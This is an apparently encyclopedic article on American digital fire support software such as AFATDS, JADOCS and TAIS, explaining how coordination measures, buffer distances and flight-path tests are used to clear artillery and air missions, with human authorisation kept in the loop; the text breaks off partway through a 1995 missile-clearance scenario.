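# Digital fire support systems and the automated clearance of fires

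## Fire missions, coordination measures and clearance

Armies use computer programs called digital fire support systems to plan, check and direct attacks by artillery, mortars, rockets, aircraft and naval guns. These programs process fire missions, each of which consists of a request to attack a target and every step in handling that request until a weapon fires. The main American program is the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). The Army uses it at every level from platoon to corps and the Marine Corps from the firing battery upward, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* (2025). A second program, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (JADOCS), links the headquarters of several services when they must agree on a target.

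The software's jobs include gunnery, which is calculating where to point the barrel, and clearance of fires. Clearance means confirming that an attack will not endanger friendly forces, aircraft or protected people and places, and that those with a say have agreed. It is needed because artillery crews rarely see what they are firing at. A howitzer may stand 15 kilometres from its target, with friendly units, aircraft and villages in between, and its crew knows only what others have reported about them. Armies therefore draw lines and areas on the map, give each one an owner and a rule, and check every mission against them.

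### From observer to gun

In a hypothetical case, an observer with an infantry company sees an enemy mortar team firing from an orchard. They work out the orchard's map position, describe the target and ask for artillery, by voice or on a handheld device. At this stage the observer decides only what to report and what to request.

The request goes to the fire support element, the headquarters staff cell that plans and coordinates fires for the commander whose infantry or tanks hold the ground. The cell decides whether to attack the mortar, with which weapon and how soon, based mostly on the commander's earlier guidance about which targets come first and which weapons suit them. AFATDS helps by ranking targets from sensor data and analysing possible attacks using the commander's guidance and the current situation. The fire support element is also responsible for clearance, and no gun should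 fire until clearance is complete.

The approved mission then goes to the fire direction center, which turns it into orders and firing data. The center's officer picks the guns, the number of rounds and the type of shell and fuze. Its computers then produce a bearing, an elevation and a propellant charge for each gun. The crew sets those figures, loads, and fires on command. Crew members cannot see the orchard and do not decide whether it is a proper target, but they, like anyone else in the chain, may call a halt if they notice a danger. American gunners do this with the words "check firing". The observer watches the shells land and sends corrections.

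*Joint Fire Support* (2019), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual on the subject, places the authority to attack with the joint force commander responsible for the area of operations, so none of these people holds it in their own right. This commander leads forces from more than one service, communicates the criteria for attack through rules of engagement and special instructions, and may delegate the decision to subordinates. Delegation can extend to a single aircrew carrying out every step against a fleeting target, from finding it to approving the attack. The officer who approves the orchard mission also acts on delegated authority, subject to the commander's criteria.

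*Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander* (Bailey, 2014) describes how Army officers use AFATDS and JADOCS to refer some targets to higher headquarters. A brigade targeting officer checks whether a target in AFATDS meets the criteria for a joint time-sensitive target, one the joint force wants to hit before the chance passes. If it does, the officer shares it through JADOCS. The division commander then either uses Army weapons or nominates the target to the joint task force, whose commander chooses the service and the weapon.

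### What clearance covers

To clear the orchard mission, the staff first checks the ground: who is near the orchard and whose area it lies in. Each unit has a zone of responsibility, and other units need its agreement to fire into it. If the orchard lies just over the boundary, the neighbouring battalion has to agree, because it is the unit most likely to know whether one of its patrols has moved up to the orchard wall. The staff also checks the area around the aim point, because rounds can miss and fragments spread.

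The staff also has to consider the whole flight path. A shell on a 15-kilometre flight climbs well above a kilometre, into airspace that helicopters, drones and jets also use. An airspace measure is a corridor or volume of air that commanders have reserved or restricted for aircraft, and a shell or missile may cross it only after coordination. If the flight path crosses a helicopter corridor, the staff can wait, choose other guns or ask the controllers to move the aircraft.

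The rules on protected people and places are harder to draw on a map, though some have coordinates. A no-strike list names places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack. A restricted target list names targets that they may attack only within stated limits, such as a power station that they may disable but not destroy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2019 revision discusses the two lists separately to make the importance of each clear. Other rules have no location, such as those on how certain an identification must be or how much expected harm to civilians an officer of a given rank may accept.

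Software handles the geometric part of clearance best. It compares a mission's target and flight path with the stored coordination measures and reports any conflict. If it finds none, the mission breaks no rule attached to a shape in the database, but that alone does not authorise the mission. The test does not determine whether the people at the target are a mortar team or farmers, or how civilian harm weighs against military gain. A patrol may also have strayed from its reported position, or the person at the keyboard may lack the delegated authority to approve the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still require positive identification and validation, even for targets that appear with only minutes to spare.

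A mission that conflicts with a coordination measure may, for most measures, still go ahead if the measure's owner consents. The geometric test shows whose agreement the staff still needs under the measures. Authorisation is a separate step, taken by a person or under rules that a person has set.

### The main coordination measures

A coordination measure is a line or area, with rules and an owner, that marks where fires may go freely and where they need agreement. American doctrine calls this a "fire support coordination measure". Permissive measures, which include coordinated fire lines, fire support coordination lines and free-fire areas, speed up attacks by removing a need for agreement. Restrictive measures, which include restrictive fire lines, no-fire areas and restrictive fire areas, protect people or things by adding a need for agreement or by forbidding fire.

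| Measure | Who usually sets it | Rule for firing |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fire line | A brigade or division | Beyond the line, artillery, mortars and other surface weapons may fire within that headquarters' boundaries without further ground coordination. Short of it, they need the agreement of the unit that owns the zone. |
| Fire support coordination line | The land or amphibious force commander | Short of the line, all attackers must coordinate with that commander. Beyond it, they must coordinate with the other commanders whom the attack affects. |
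| Free-fire area | A division or higher headquarters | Any weapon may fire into the area without further coordination with the headquarters that set it. |
| Restrictive fire line | The common commander of two friendly forces moving toward each other | Neither force may fire across the line, or let the effects of its fire cross, without the other's agreement. |
| No-fire area | The commander responsible for the area | Nobody may fire into the area or let effects reach it, unless the headquarters that set it approves a particular mission or a friendly unit must defend itself against an enemy inside. |
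| Restrictive fire area | A battalion or higher headquarters | Attacks within the stated limits may proceed. Anything beyond those limits needs the agreement of the headquarters that set the area. |

Permissive measures remove fewer requirements than their names suggest. A free-fire area removes the need to coordinate with one headquarters, but the mission still requires airspace coordination, and the rules of engagement still apply at the target. A coordinated fire line similarly removes the need for coordination on the ground but not in the air.

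The fire support coordination line poses a different problem because commanders move it as their troops advance. A target beyond the line in the morning may be short of it by noon, and an air mission against it then needs the land commander's coordination. According to Defense Update's *Automated Deep Operations Coordination System*, the forerunner of JADOCS had a tool that showed which targets a shift of the line had exposed or covered, and how the shift affected missions already on the day's list of air sorties.

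The Joint Chiefs of Staff also reworded the definitions of four of the six measures in 2019: the coordinated fire line, the free-fire area, the restrictive fire line and the restrictive fire area. Airspace measures have caused more confusion. In *COORDINATION MEASURES*, Roberts, Shafer and Pope (2022), three specialists in airspace and joint fires, wrote that they had long believed, wrongly, that an airspace measure protected the aircraft inside it from artillery. They found more than 160 usages across joint and NATO doctrine. Some measures counted as fire support measures in one joint manual and as airspace measures in another.

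In 2010 a working group of airspace, fires and command specialists agreed on five standard airspace measures that every airspace and fires system was to recognise: restricted operating zones, air corridors, coordination altitudes, no-fly areas and high-density airspace control zones. All five were to carry the same rule, that nobody flies or shoots through without coordination. A first round of cuts reduced 168 usages of all kinds of measure to 97, in seven categories. This account comes from Roberts and his co-authors, who had a hand in the agreement, and the agreement does not guarantee that every program now applies the rule. The meaning of a measure matters so much to software because a program applies whatever rule its designers attached to the name, whereas an experienced officer who sees an ambiguous corridor on a map can telephone and ask what it is for.

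### Clearance by map and voice

Before computers made the comparison, a fire support element worked from a paper map under a sheet of clear plastic. Soldiers drew the boundaries, coordination measures and known unit positions on the plastic in grease pencil, and redrew them as orders and radio reports came in. When a request arrived, an officer plotted the target and checked what was near it. The element then called the neighbouring battalion about the ground, the air liaison staff about aircraft, and the operations desk about patrols. Each checked its own map and answered. The officer then released the mission to the fire direction center.

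*Task Analysis for Coordinate, Synchronize, and Integrate Fire Support* (McIlroy, Mullen and colleagues, 1996), written for the US Army Research Institute, sets out the intricate tasks this work involved in a brigade combat team. Mistakes were easy to make. Every headquarters kept its own copy of the lines, so when one staff moved a boundary, the other maps were wrong until somebody redrew it. Mistakes also happened over voice, where a listener who wrote 354 instead of 345 in a six-figure grid reference misplaced the target by 900 metres. The calls also took time, during which the mortar team in the orchard could leave.

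An advantage of voice clearance was that the officer at the other end could mention a patrol that nobody had plotted, or object for a reason that the map did not show. Software replaces the plastic overlay with stored measures, and the radio call with a clearance request, a message to the owner of any measure that the mission conflicts with. If the program finds no conflict, it sends no request, and the officer who might have mentioned the patrol is not consulted.

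### From TACFIRE to AFATDS and JADOCS

The Army's first artillery computers did gunnery calculations. In *From Vietnam to the future* (Rogers, 2025), a retired captain who joined the artillery in 1966 remembers that two soldiers could calculate faster than the Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer. The Tactical Fire Direction System (TACFIRE) followed and passed fire missions between headquarters as digital messages. The Initial Fire Support Automated System was its interim successor until AFATDS was ready.

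AFATDS began as a research effort in the early 1980s and moved to procurement in 1989. Accounts differ on when troops first had it. Demarest (2023), in *US Army seeks industry input for overhaul of aging artillery software*, puts the first deployment in 1995, whereas AFCEA's *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark* reports that the 1st Cavalry Division received it in 1996, the year it became an official system of record. Its designers aimed for 120 fire requests an hour at brigade level, or one every 30 seconds. That target does not measure how fast people can answer the questions a request raises.

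In the language of the 1980s, AFATDS was a rule-based expert system, a form of artificial intelligence built from if-then statements. For example, if an aim point lies inside a no-fire area, the program reports a conflict. Engineers now regard such logic as ordinary software. A reviewer can trace a result back to the rule and data that produced it, but the program can't detect a conflict if nobody wrote the rule or entered the data. The Iraq war of 2003 exposed such gaps. AFCEA reports that users sent back 107 comments and recommendations. Later versions added automatic location of friendly units. Until then the program had shown only units that contributed directly to fire support, so an infantry platoon with no such role could be missing from the screen.

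JADOCS, by contrast, grew from the Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (ADOCS), which began as a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and was later used in several theatres. Defense Update counted more than 5,000 systems in US Army use. ADOCS checked missions against the no-strike and restricted target lists throughout their preparation and continually compared them with protected airspace. Defense Update presents these checks as a way to eliminate collateral damage and friendly fire but gives no error rates to show how well they work. JADOCS kept the role of coordinating between headquarters, and staff officers can run it on an approved laptop.

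In 2014, Bailey reported a plan to merge AFATDS and JADOCS into one web-based system. The Army was still treating them separately in November 2023, when it asked industry for help modernising AFATDS and developing a new program, the Joint Targeting Command and Coordination Suite. Demarest reported that the new program would replace JADOCS.

The Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) is replacing AFATDS, though official texts expand the abbreviation AXS in more than one way. The Army is making the change because AFATDS is a single block of software and each update requires an extensive process, according to U.S. Army's *AFATDS GETS AN UPGRADE*. The 4th Infantry Division began moving all its fires to AXS in September 2025. U.S. Army's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific* describes forward observers in the 25th Infantry Division feeding sensor data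 into AXS from handheld devices. In May 2026 a battalion of Paladin self-propelled howitzers became the first of its type to fire with AXS, according to U.S. Army's *Four Decades of Thunder*.

AXS is part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's programme to replace separate command systems with applications on shared data. *'Ready, but not done'* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported that only the 4th and 25th divisions had been testing NGC2 by the end of July 2026, and that officials gave no delivery timetable for other divisions. The headquarters of I Corps was to receive it later that year, according to *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026). Raytheon has a contract to update AFATDS until December 2029, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, expects AXS to have "essentially" replaced it by 2030. Most American artillery units, and the Marine Corps, were therefore still clearing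 fires with AFATDS in late 2026.

It is unclear whether headquarters were still using JADOCS in late 2026. *A Call to Evolve Our ASCA* (Field Artillery Professional Bulletin, 2026) suggests they were, since it describes the fielding of replacements for older American fires systems as still under way. Allied armies run their own programs, including ADLER in Germany, ATLAS in France and FC BISA in Britain. They exchange fire missions with AFATDS through a common protocol under the Artillery Systems Cooperation Activities. The article warns that this protocol could become the weakest link in coalition fires as the American programs change.

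## Testing a mission against the measures

The geometric test compares the measures in force with the mission's aim point, weapon and flight path. AFATDS runs this test on every mission it processes. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on choices that officers make before the first mission arrives, above all the buffer distance they set around the aim point.

### The measure record

A stored measure is a short record with five main fields.

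| Field | What it holds | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Type | No-fire area, coordinated fire line, air corridor and so on | Fixes the rule that applies |
| Shape | The points of a line, the corners of an area, the centre and radius of a circle, or the centreline and width of a corridor | Fixes where the measure lies |
| Owner | The headquarters that set the measure | Identifies who must agree if a mission conflicts with it |
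| Times in force | A start and an end | Removes measures that do not apply at the time of firing |
| Heights | A floor and a ceiling, for airspace measures | Shows whether a shell passes through, over or under |

The U.S. Army's *Army Airspace Command and Control in a Combat Zone* (2002) has a similar list for airspace measures: use, user, location, time and altitude. The user is the unit that flies in the airspace, not necessarily the headquarters that reserved it.

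An error in the type field is the most harmful, because a clerk can enter the same corners as either a free-fire area or a no-fire area, which have opposite effects. There are especially many airspace types. A later edition of the U.S. Army manual has separate tables for corridors and routes, restricted operations zones, air defence areas, special-use airspace and several other categories.

Zones of responsibility are also stored areas with owners, whereas a boundary between two battalions is only a line on the display. Colonel James Boatner, who then managed the Army's requirements for artillery software, stressed this difference in Field Artillery (2002), the artillery's professional magazine. In AFATDS at that time, a boundary never triggered a clearance request, and only the zone did. A staff that drew its boundaries carefully but forgot to enter the zones would have had no check on fire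 into a neighbour's ground.

### The test on the ground

According to Boatner, a mission conflicts if its target lies in another unit's zone, if the fire crosses a restrictive measure, or if the target lies short of a permissive one. AFATDS then displays a warning and sends a clearance request. Fire into the observer's own zone needs no request to the zone's owner, because the Army assumes that observers who call for fire on their own unit's ground can see the target or have already cleared the mission.

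The program therefore needs a record of which unit each observer supports. Staff enter these relationships when they set up the system, and a wrong entry makes the program treat another unit's zone as the observer's own.

The code of AFATDS is not public, but standard plane geometry is enough for a check of this kind. The program turns the reported grid reference into an aim point, P, with coordinates x and y in metres. It then looks up the buffer distance, b, for the weapon and treats every point within b of P as part of the target. The result is a circle, which the program compares with each measure in force. The method depends on the measure's shape:

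- For a circular area with centre C and radius r, the two circles touch if the distance from P to C is no more than r + b.
- For an area with straight sides, the program draws a ray from P in any direction and counts the sides that the ray crosses. An odd number means that P is inside the area. If P is outside, the buffer still reaches the area when the nearest side is no more than b away.
- For a straight line from A to B, the program calculates s = (xB − xA)(yP − yA) − (yB − yA)(xP − xA). If s is positive, P is to the left of someone walking from A to B, and if s is negative, P is to the right. The size of s divided by the length of AB is the distance from P to the line. Real lines bend, so the program has to work through them segment by segment.

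What counts as a conflict depends on the type of measure. A no-fire area raises a conflict if the buffer touches it at all. For a free-fire area or the observer's own zone, the mission is free of conflict only if the whole buffer stays inside. A coordinated fire line raises a conflict if the aim point is on the friendly side or within b of the line. For a restrictive fire line, which separates two friendly forces, the program also needs the position of the guns. There is a conflict if the guns and target are on opposite sides, or if the buffer crosses the line.

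Finally, the program reads the owner field of every measure in conflict to address the clearance requests.

### The orchard again

Suppose the orchard with the enemy mortar lies inside the battalion's zone, a square with sides of 5 kilometres. The mortar is 4,600 metres east and 2,000 metres north of the zone's south-west corner. The eastern edge, where a neighbouring battalion's zone begins, is therefore 400 metres from the mortar. A school stands 4,300 metres east and 2,600 metres north of the same corner, in the middle of a circular no-fire area with a radius of 200 metres. The distance from the mortar to the school is √(300² + 600²), or 671 metres, which leaves 471 metres between the mortar and the edge of the no-fire area.

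With a 300-metre buffer, howitzers can attack the mortar and the test finds no conflict. With a 600-metre buffer, the circle reaches both the neighbour's zone and the no-fire area, and two headquarters receive a request. An air attack with a 500-metre buffer also conflicts with both. The target, the school and the boundary are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of the buffer setting.

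Suppose a second platoon of the same battalion is resting behind the orchard wall. Under the rules Boatner described, the test finds no conflict as long as the buffer does not reach the school or the boundary, because the platoon is in its own battalion's zone and no measure surrounds it. The observer may also be able to see the mortar but not the platoon.

### Buffer distances

Officers enter the buffer distances when they first set up AFATDS, and Boatner urged commanders to approve them in person. The Army's February 2001 handbook for AFATDS leaders recommended 300 metres for cannon and rockets and 500 metres for air attack.

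A simple model shows how strongly the buffer radius, b, affects the number of conflicts. In the model, targets are spread evenly over a square zone with sides of length L, and a target raises a conflict whenever its buffer reaches the edge. The targets that raise no conflict lie in an inner square with sides of L − 2b, which makes up (1 − 2b/L)² of the zone. The share of targets flagged is therefore 1 − (1 − 2b/L)².

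| Side of zone | 300 m buffer | 500 m buffer | 600 m buffer | 2,000 m buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 23% | 36% | 42% | 96% |
| 10 km | 12% | 19% | 23% | 64% |
| 20 km | 6% | 10% | 12% | 36% |

In a 5-kilometre zone, a buffer of 2,000 metres leaves an inner square only 1 kilometre across, and nearly every mission needs a neighbour's agreement. When the buffer b is small compared with the zone's width L, the share of missions that conflict is close to 4b/L, so doubling the buffer or halving the width nearly doubles the number of conflicts. A buffer that suits a brigade can therefore create more conflicts than a battalion can handle. Real targets are not spread evenly, and an enemy who fights along the boundary between two battalions will produce more conflicts than the formula predicts.

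The circle also only approximates the danger area. Artillery rounds usually scatter more along the line of fire than across it, so a circle long enough to cover the scatter is wider than it needs to be. Using one size of circle for all cannon also ignores range, although shells scatter more at 20 kilometres than at 8. A more detailed program could use an ellipse that changes with the weapon, shell and range, which would raise fewer needless conflicts, but an officer could no longer check the result with a ruler.

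Buffers protect people near the aim point from rounds that miss it, but they offer much less protection if the aim point itself is wrong. A 900-metre error from a misheard grid reference would exceed a buffer of 300 or 600 metres. Digital messages prevent the mishearing but do not correct errors in the original measurement. Lieutenant General Benjamin Griffin, who had commanded the 4th Infantry Division, described two examples in an interview in the same issue of Field Artillery. The lasers on the division's newest tanks did not measure a distant target's position accurately enough for a first-round hit, so soldiers had to correct the fire by observation. Positions from drones were also less accurate at certain camera angles. AFATDS could not detect such errors from the measures alone, since a wrong position can be as clear of every line and area as the right one.

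### The October 2001 exercise

The 4th Infantry Division, the Army's first division with a full set of digital command systems, tried much wider buffers during Division Capstone Exercise II in October 2001. In the exercise, headquarters fought a simulated battle in Balkan terrain, over an area 120 kilometres wide and 200 deep. The opposing force placed its rocket launchers in towns to make the Americans choose between holding fire and killing civilians.

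Colonel Charles Allen, who commanded the division's artillery, explained the response in Field Artillery. His staff drew more than 400 no-fire areas and restrictive fire areas around towns and protected sites. When AFATDS detected a mission inside one of them, it prompted the staff to coordinate, and one of a small group of senior commanders decided whether to attack. The measures in this case were meant to refer the decision to someone with the authority to make it, rather than forbid fire outright.

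The division also set buffers of 600 metres for cannon and 2,000 metres for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which fires salvos of rockets over a wide area. These were twice and nearly seven times the recommended figure, respectively. Boatner reported that these larger buffers produced many more clearance requests. He also wrote that civilian casualties stayed low throughout the fight and that the brigade commanders thought their fires were responsive and the controls adequate.

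Wide buffers around hundreds of areas greatly increase the share of the map where an aim point causes a conflict. Neither officer gave the size of the areas, but if each was a circle with a radius of 500 metres, 400 of them would cover 1.3 percent of the battle area without buffers. A 300-metre buffer would raise the share to 3.4 percent, a 600-metre buffer to 6.3 percent, and a 2,000-metre buffer to about 33 percent, or somewhat less where circles overlap. Since the enemy was hiding in the towns, the share of missions in conflict was probably much higher than the share of the map.

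It is hard to say how much the buffers contributed to the low casualties. Neither officer published the number of requests, the number of simulated casualties or the time clearance took, and the division did not repeat the battle with 300-metre buffers for comparison. The 400 areas, the rules of engagement and the senior commanders' decisions could all have produced the same result. The casualties were simulated, so they depended on the simulation's assumptions about where civilians were. One officer managed the software's requirements and the other commanded the artillery in the exercise, so both had a stake in the outcome.

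Allen acknowledged that some officers disagreed with the approach. They thought so many areas slowed the artillery too much, and that troops under fire have a right to defend themselves anyway. He replied that even fire in self-defence must be proportionate, and that someone has to make the decision deliberately. He conceded that some requests were needless. Several times, the staff learned that a town inside a protected area was empty or held only by enemy troops, and regular updates would have avoided some of the prompts.

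### The check on friendly units

In early 2002, AFATDS displayed friendly units but did not test missions against them. Neither a unit's symbol nor the trace of the front line triggered a clearance request. Boatner wrote that a future version would add a friendly-unit check once the live position feed matured. The feed came from a vehicle-mounted system called Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below (FBCB2).

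At least part of this arrived within a few years. According to AFCEA, an update issued after the invasion of Iraq added data from Blue Force Tracking, the devices that report friendly vehicles' positions, so that users could check faster for the risk of fratricide. The next version, 6.4, was due to take the FBCB2 feed directly and include more automated steps to avoid fratricide. Raytheon's programme manager described a longer-term plan in which a soldier at an FBCB2 screen could use AFATDS to check whether a proposed attack was safe for friendly troops and clear of no-strike places.

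It is less certain that the check ever sent a clearance request to any friendly unit inside the buffer, as Boatner's readers would have expected. AFCEA's account fits that design, but it also fits a simpler one in which the operator has to notice nearby units on the map. The difference is large for anyone who specifies such software, because an automatic comparison runs on every mission, including those no person looks at, whereas a better map helps only when somebody is watching it.

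Old position data would have limited either design. In the 2003 war, soldiers with FBCB2 saw their own positions update within 10 to 15 seconds, but other friendly units' positions took several minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour may be 1,500 metres from its symbol if its last report is three minutes old, so a 300-metre buffer gives it almost no protection.

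A sound check would therefore enlarge the buffer as the report ages, to b + vt, where v is the unit's likely speed and t is the age of the report. That comes to 1,800 metres for the vehicle and 500 metres for a patrol on foot at 4 kilometres an hour. However, many foot patrols carried no transmitter, so a space that looked empty on the display could still have soldiers in it. Griffin told the magazine that the Army could not rest until it had a picture of its dismounted soldiers as well as its vehicles.

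### The test of the flight path

A shell can cross an aircraft's path even when its target is clear of every measure on the ground. AFATDS designers provided for this early. In November 1995, ALSSA, a US military centre that writes procedures for several services, described a planned attack on an enemy missile launcher in which AFATDS flagged the American missile's path because it crossed an air corridor. The Army's liaison team at the air headquarters had entered the corridor into the system beforehand.

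To run this test, the program needs the height of the shell along its path. Without air resistance, the path is a parabola. If the shell leaves the gun at an angle a and lands at a distance R on level ground, its height y at a distance x from the gun is

y = x tan(a) (1 − x/R).

At 45 degrees and a range of 15 kilometres, the shell is 3.3 kilometres up when it is 5 kilometres out. At that point it would cross a corridor between 3.0 and 3.5 kilometres but pass well above one between 1 and 2 kilometres. The corridor's location matters as much as its height, because the shell is between 1 and 2 kilometres up from 1.1 to 2.4 kilometres out and again from 12.6 to 13.9 kilometres out. It would therefore cross a low corridor near the guns or the target.

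The launch angle makes an equally large difference. A gun can usually reach the same target with a flat shot or a steep one. Without air resistance, the same propellant charge would reach it at either 30 or 60 degrees.

| Launch angle | Highest point | Height 5 km out | Corridor at 1–2 km | Corridor at 3.0–3.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.2 km | 1.9 km | Crosses | Passes below |
| 45° | 3.75 km | 3.3 km | Passes above | Crosses |
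| 60° | 6.5 km | 5.8 km | Passes above | Passes above |

The fire direction center may be able to remove a conflict in the air by choosing another angle, although a steeper shot stays in the air longer and may meet other aircraft higher up. Drag slows real shells, so their highest point is nearer the target than the gun, and they come down more steeply than they went up. Artillery computers account for this with firing tables or detailed simulations. A careful test also widens the path to allow for scatter and the spacing between guns.

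The ground test can start as soon as the observer has reported a target, but the air test needs a flight path, so it has to wait until somebody has chosen the guns and at least estimated the shell's highest point. Lieutenant Colonel Pat Proctor explained in Redleg Update (2016), a newsletter of the Army's artillery branch, that the brigade's airspace staff need the gun-target line, the straight line on the map from gun to target, and the maximum ordinate, the highest point of the path. In the slowest method, the brigade passes the mission down through the battalion to the platoon that will fire, and the platoon calculates the figures and sends them back up.

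As a shortcut, Proctor recommended that the battalion's fire direction center draw rings on a paper map around each firing platoon, one for each range, and write the worst-case height beside each ring. The center takes this height from the firing tables, using the lowest charge that will reach the ring. A lower charge makes the shell slower, so at launch angles below 45 degrees it has to start more steeply and climb higher to cover the same distance. When a mission arrives, the center reads the height off the map and sends it to the airspace staff at once. The height is a worst case only for launch angles below 45 degrees, because a shot at 60 degrees goes far higher.

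The shortcut saves time but clears much more air than the shell will use. For the 45-degree shot, closing everything from the ground to the shell's highest point along the whole line creates a wall of closed air 15 kilometres long and 3.75 kilometres high. A helicopter 200 metres above the ground at the midpoint is inside the wall, even though the shell passes 3.5 kilometres overhead. A program that follows the curve avoids this false conflict, but it needs all heights measured from the same reference level. Proctor's figures are heights above the ground, whereas aircrews often fly by height above sea level. Over a plateau 800 metres above sea level, the two differ by 800 metres.

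### Planned airspace and live aircraft

Armies keep aircraft and shells apart in two ways, which the U.S. Army's *Airspace as a Weapon* calls procedural and positive control. Procedural control relies on planned measures, so everyone knows who has which block of air and when. Positive control relies on live information. Controllers must be able to locate and identify each aircraft electronically and stay in constant contact with it to give instructions.

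A flight-path test against stored measures is procedural, and its main weakness is that a reserved corridor may be empty. The 45-degree shell in the example flies for 55 seconds and takes about 7 seconds to cross a corridor 2 kilometres wide. If the corridor is in force for an hour, the program reports a conflict for this shot at any point in that hour, whether or not a helicopter is there. Live tracks could show that the corridor is clear for the next minute.

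The U.S. Army's main program for both kinds of control is the Tactical Airspace Integration System (TAIS). According to the Army's 2002 manual, TAIS tests planned measures by comparing every airspace measure in its database with every other, and it reports a conflict only if two of them overlap in location, time and altitude. The manual treats these as four dimensions, with time as the fourth. Two corridors that cross on the map are compatible if one lies above the other, or if one closes before the other opens.

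Artillery, like aircraft, enters this comparison as a user of airspace. AFATDS and TAIS exchange requests for airspace and descriptions of lines and areas, and TAIS also sends AFATDS the airspace control order, which lists the approved measures. TAIS can draw up measures for weapons from the locations and missions that other systems share. When it finds a conflict, it highlights the measures on the map, displays a text warning and sounds an alarm. The highlighting remains until the operator enters a resolution, which may be a change of route, height or time, or a decision to accept the risk.

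TAIS tracks live aircraft by combining data from radars, data links and aircraft that report their own position. In 2002, a TAIS shelter could take up to 15 such inputs. The program compares each aircraft's actual flight with the plan. If an aircraft is late or off its route, or soon will be, TAIS runs the conflict test again with the new figures. It also alerts the operator when an aircraft crosses a boundary, and the operator can then radio the pilot.

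According to the manual's preface, the software was still changing and users' own systems might lack the capabilities it described. The manual is therefore better evidence of the Army's design than of what units had. It also placed TAIS at division level and above, so brigades had to manage their airspace with other programs. Only another TAIS could show the three-dimensional picture, while other Army systems received a flat map.

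TAIS has since moved from truck-mounted shelters to web browsers. Janes (2022) reported that its maker had combined it with the Army's flight-planning program on a laptop, with a three-dimensional view and conflict detection. The maker, General Dynamics Mission Systems (2022), advertised that close integration with the Army's fire control systems speeds up clearance, but gave no times or error rates. The U.S. Army's *Tactical Airspace Integration System* credits the program with faster airspace clearance for fires in combat, also without figures.

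Planned measures save time only if pilots keep to them. Proctor, in Redleg Update, called pilots' failure to do so the biggest problem for brigades clearing airspace at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Drones, Air Force jets and above all the Army's own helicopters left their assigned airspace. The staff then stopped trusting the plan and had to clear every aircraft individually before each mission. Aviators complained that the corridors kept them from making full use of their aircraft. Proctor accepted that this might be true but argued that aviators had to give up some freedom, just as the artillery gave up some speed by waiting for clearance.

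Changes by the artillery can also disrupt the plan. In an after-action report from the 3rd Infantry Division, reposted by StrategyPage, the 4th Brigade's staff described a constant struggle to keep other users away from the hazard areas around firing positions. Corps artillery often moved these areas at the last minute. AFATDS, TAIS and the forerunner of JADOCS distributed the changes quickly, but the staff had no time to work out what the changes affected. According to the report, this made the "big sky, little bullet" theory more likely to fail. The theory is the old assumption that a shell and an aircraft are very unlikely to meet in so much air.

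### The joint air-ground cell

No single program holds everything a division needs to clear its airspace, and the artillery has no authority to move aircraft. American divisions therefore put the people involved in one room, the joint air-ground integration center. The need has grown since October 2022, when Army doctrine made the division the Army's main tactical formation. According to DVIDS, divisions must plan for every user of their airspace and respond to changes during ground operations.

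Four officers of the 82nd Airborne Division described the cell in the Field Artillery Association's *JAGIC*, after their headquarters had trained eight allied headquarters from four countries in 2023 and 2024. They defined it most simply by who sits together: artillery, air defence and Army aviation staff, intelligence officers, liaison officers and the Air Force's air support operations center, which directs air attacks and controls airspace for the division. Everyone can look at their own system and talk to the others without telephoning.

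For the orchard mission, the artillery staff would give the gun-target line and the highest point of the shell's path. The airspace staff would compare them with the planned measures and the live tracks. If a helicopter was in the corridor, the aviation officer could ask its crew to hold for a minute, or the artillery staff could ask for a different launch angle. The cell can settle this itself only in airspace that a higher headquarters has assigned to the division. Elsewhere, it has to coordinate with outside controllers.

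The 82nd's officers stressed that the cell's members must have authority from their own service or branch to make decisions, because a liaison officer who has to call for permission brings back the delay the cell is meant to remove. They also warned against treating the cell as an artillery office or taking its members away to plan later operations. The cell's work covers the next 24 hours, and its decisions must stay within the division commander's existing guidance on targets, priorities and coordination measures.

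## Deciding what happens to a mission that fails the test

The owner of a measure may agree to a mission that conflicts with it, so designers of clearance software must decide how firmly the program stops such a mission and who may release it. They have four main options.

| Response | What happens to the mission | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | It continues, and the screen displays the conflict | The operator, by carrying on |
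| Hold | It waits for a reply to a clearance request | The owner of the measure |
| Recommend denial | It stops until a person accepts or rejects the recommendation | The person reviewing it |
| Block | It ends | Nobody, unless someone changes the mission or the measure |

A warning adds little delay, but it protects nobody if the operator misses it. A block works even if the operator is careless, but it also stops missions that the owner would have approved at once, and troops under attack may not have time to get a measure changed. A hold leaves the decision with the owner, but the mission has to wait for an answer.

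AFATDS combines the first three. In Colonel Boatner's account in Field Artillery, the warning is a yellow marker in the intervention window, the screen where an operator reviews missions, and a clearance request goes out with it. AFATDS also works out how to attack each target and may recommend denying the mission. Boatner does not list the causes of a "Deny", but it is a separate flag from "Coordination Required", which concerns other people's agreement. The operator can accept, reject or modify any recommendation, and the window displays the alternatives. Boatner describes no conflict that AFATDS blocks outright.

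The owner's consent may have to come from a senior officer. In the 4th Infantry Division's exercise of October 2001, the corps commander delegated decisions on targets in built-up areas to the division commanders. The 4th's commander delegated them further, to the assistant division commanders, the artillery commander and the brigade commanders. Colonel Allen wrote in Field Artillery that a military lawyer and a civil affairs officer advised whoever had to decide. They considered the type of enemy unit, its effect on friendly troops and the likely harm to civilians. The lawyer then recorded the circumstances and the decision to fire or hold back.

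### The 1995 missile scenario

The early example of an American missile crossing an air corridor shows the full exchange between the program and the people around it. Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, sets it out in these steps:

1. An intelligence system reports an enemy surface-to-surface missile. The report reaches AFATDS at the corps's deep operations cell, which coordinates attacks far behind the enemy's front line.
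2. AFATDS checks the target against the commander's list of the most rewarding targets, pairs it with a weapon and finds that the weapon's path crosses the corridor.
3. An amber warning appears in the corps operator's intervention window, and the operator clicks "OK".
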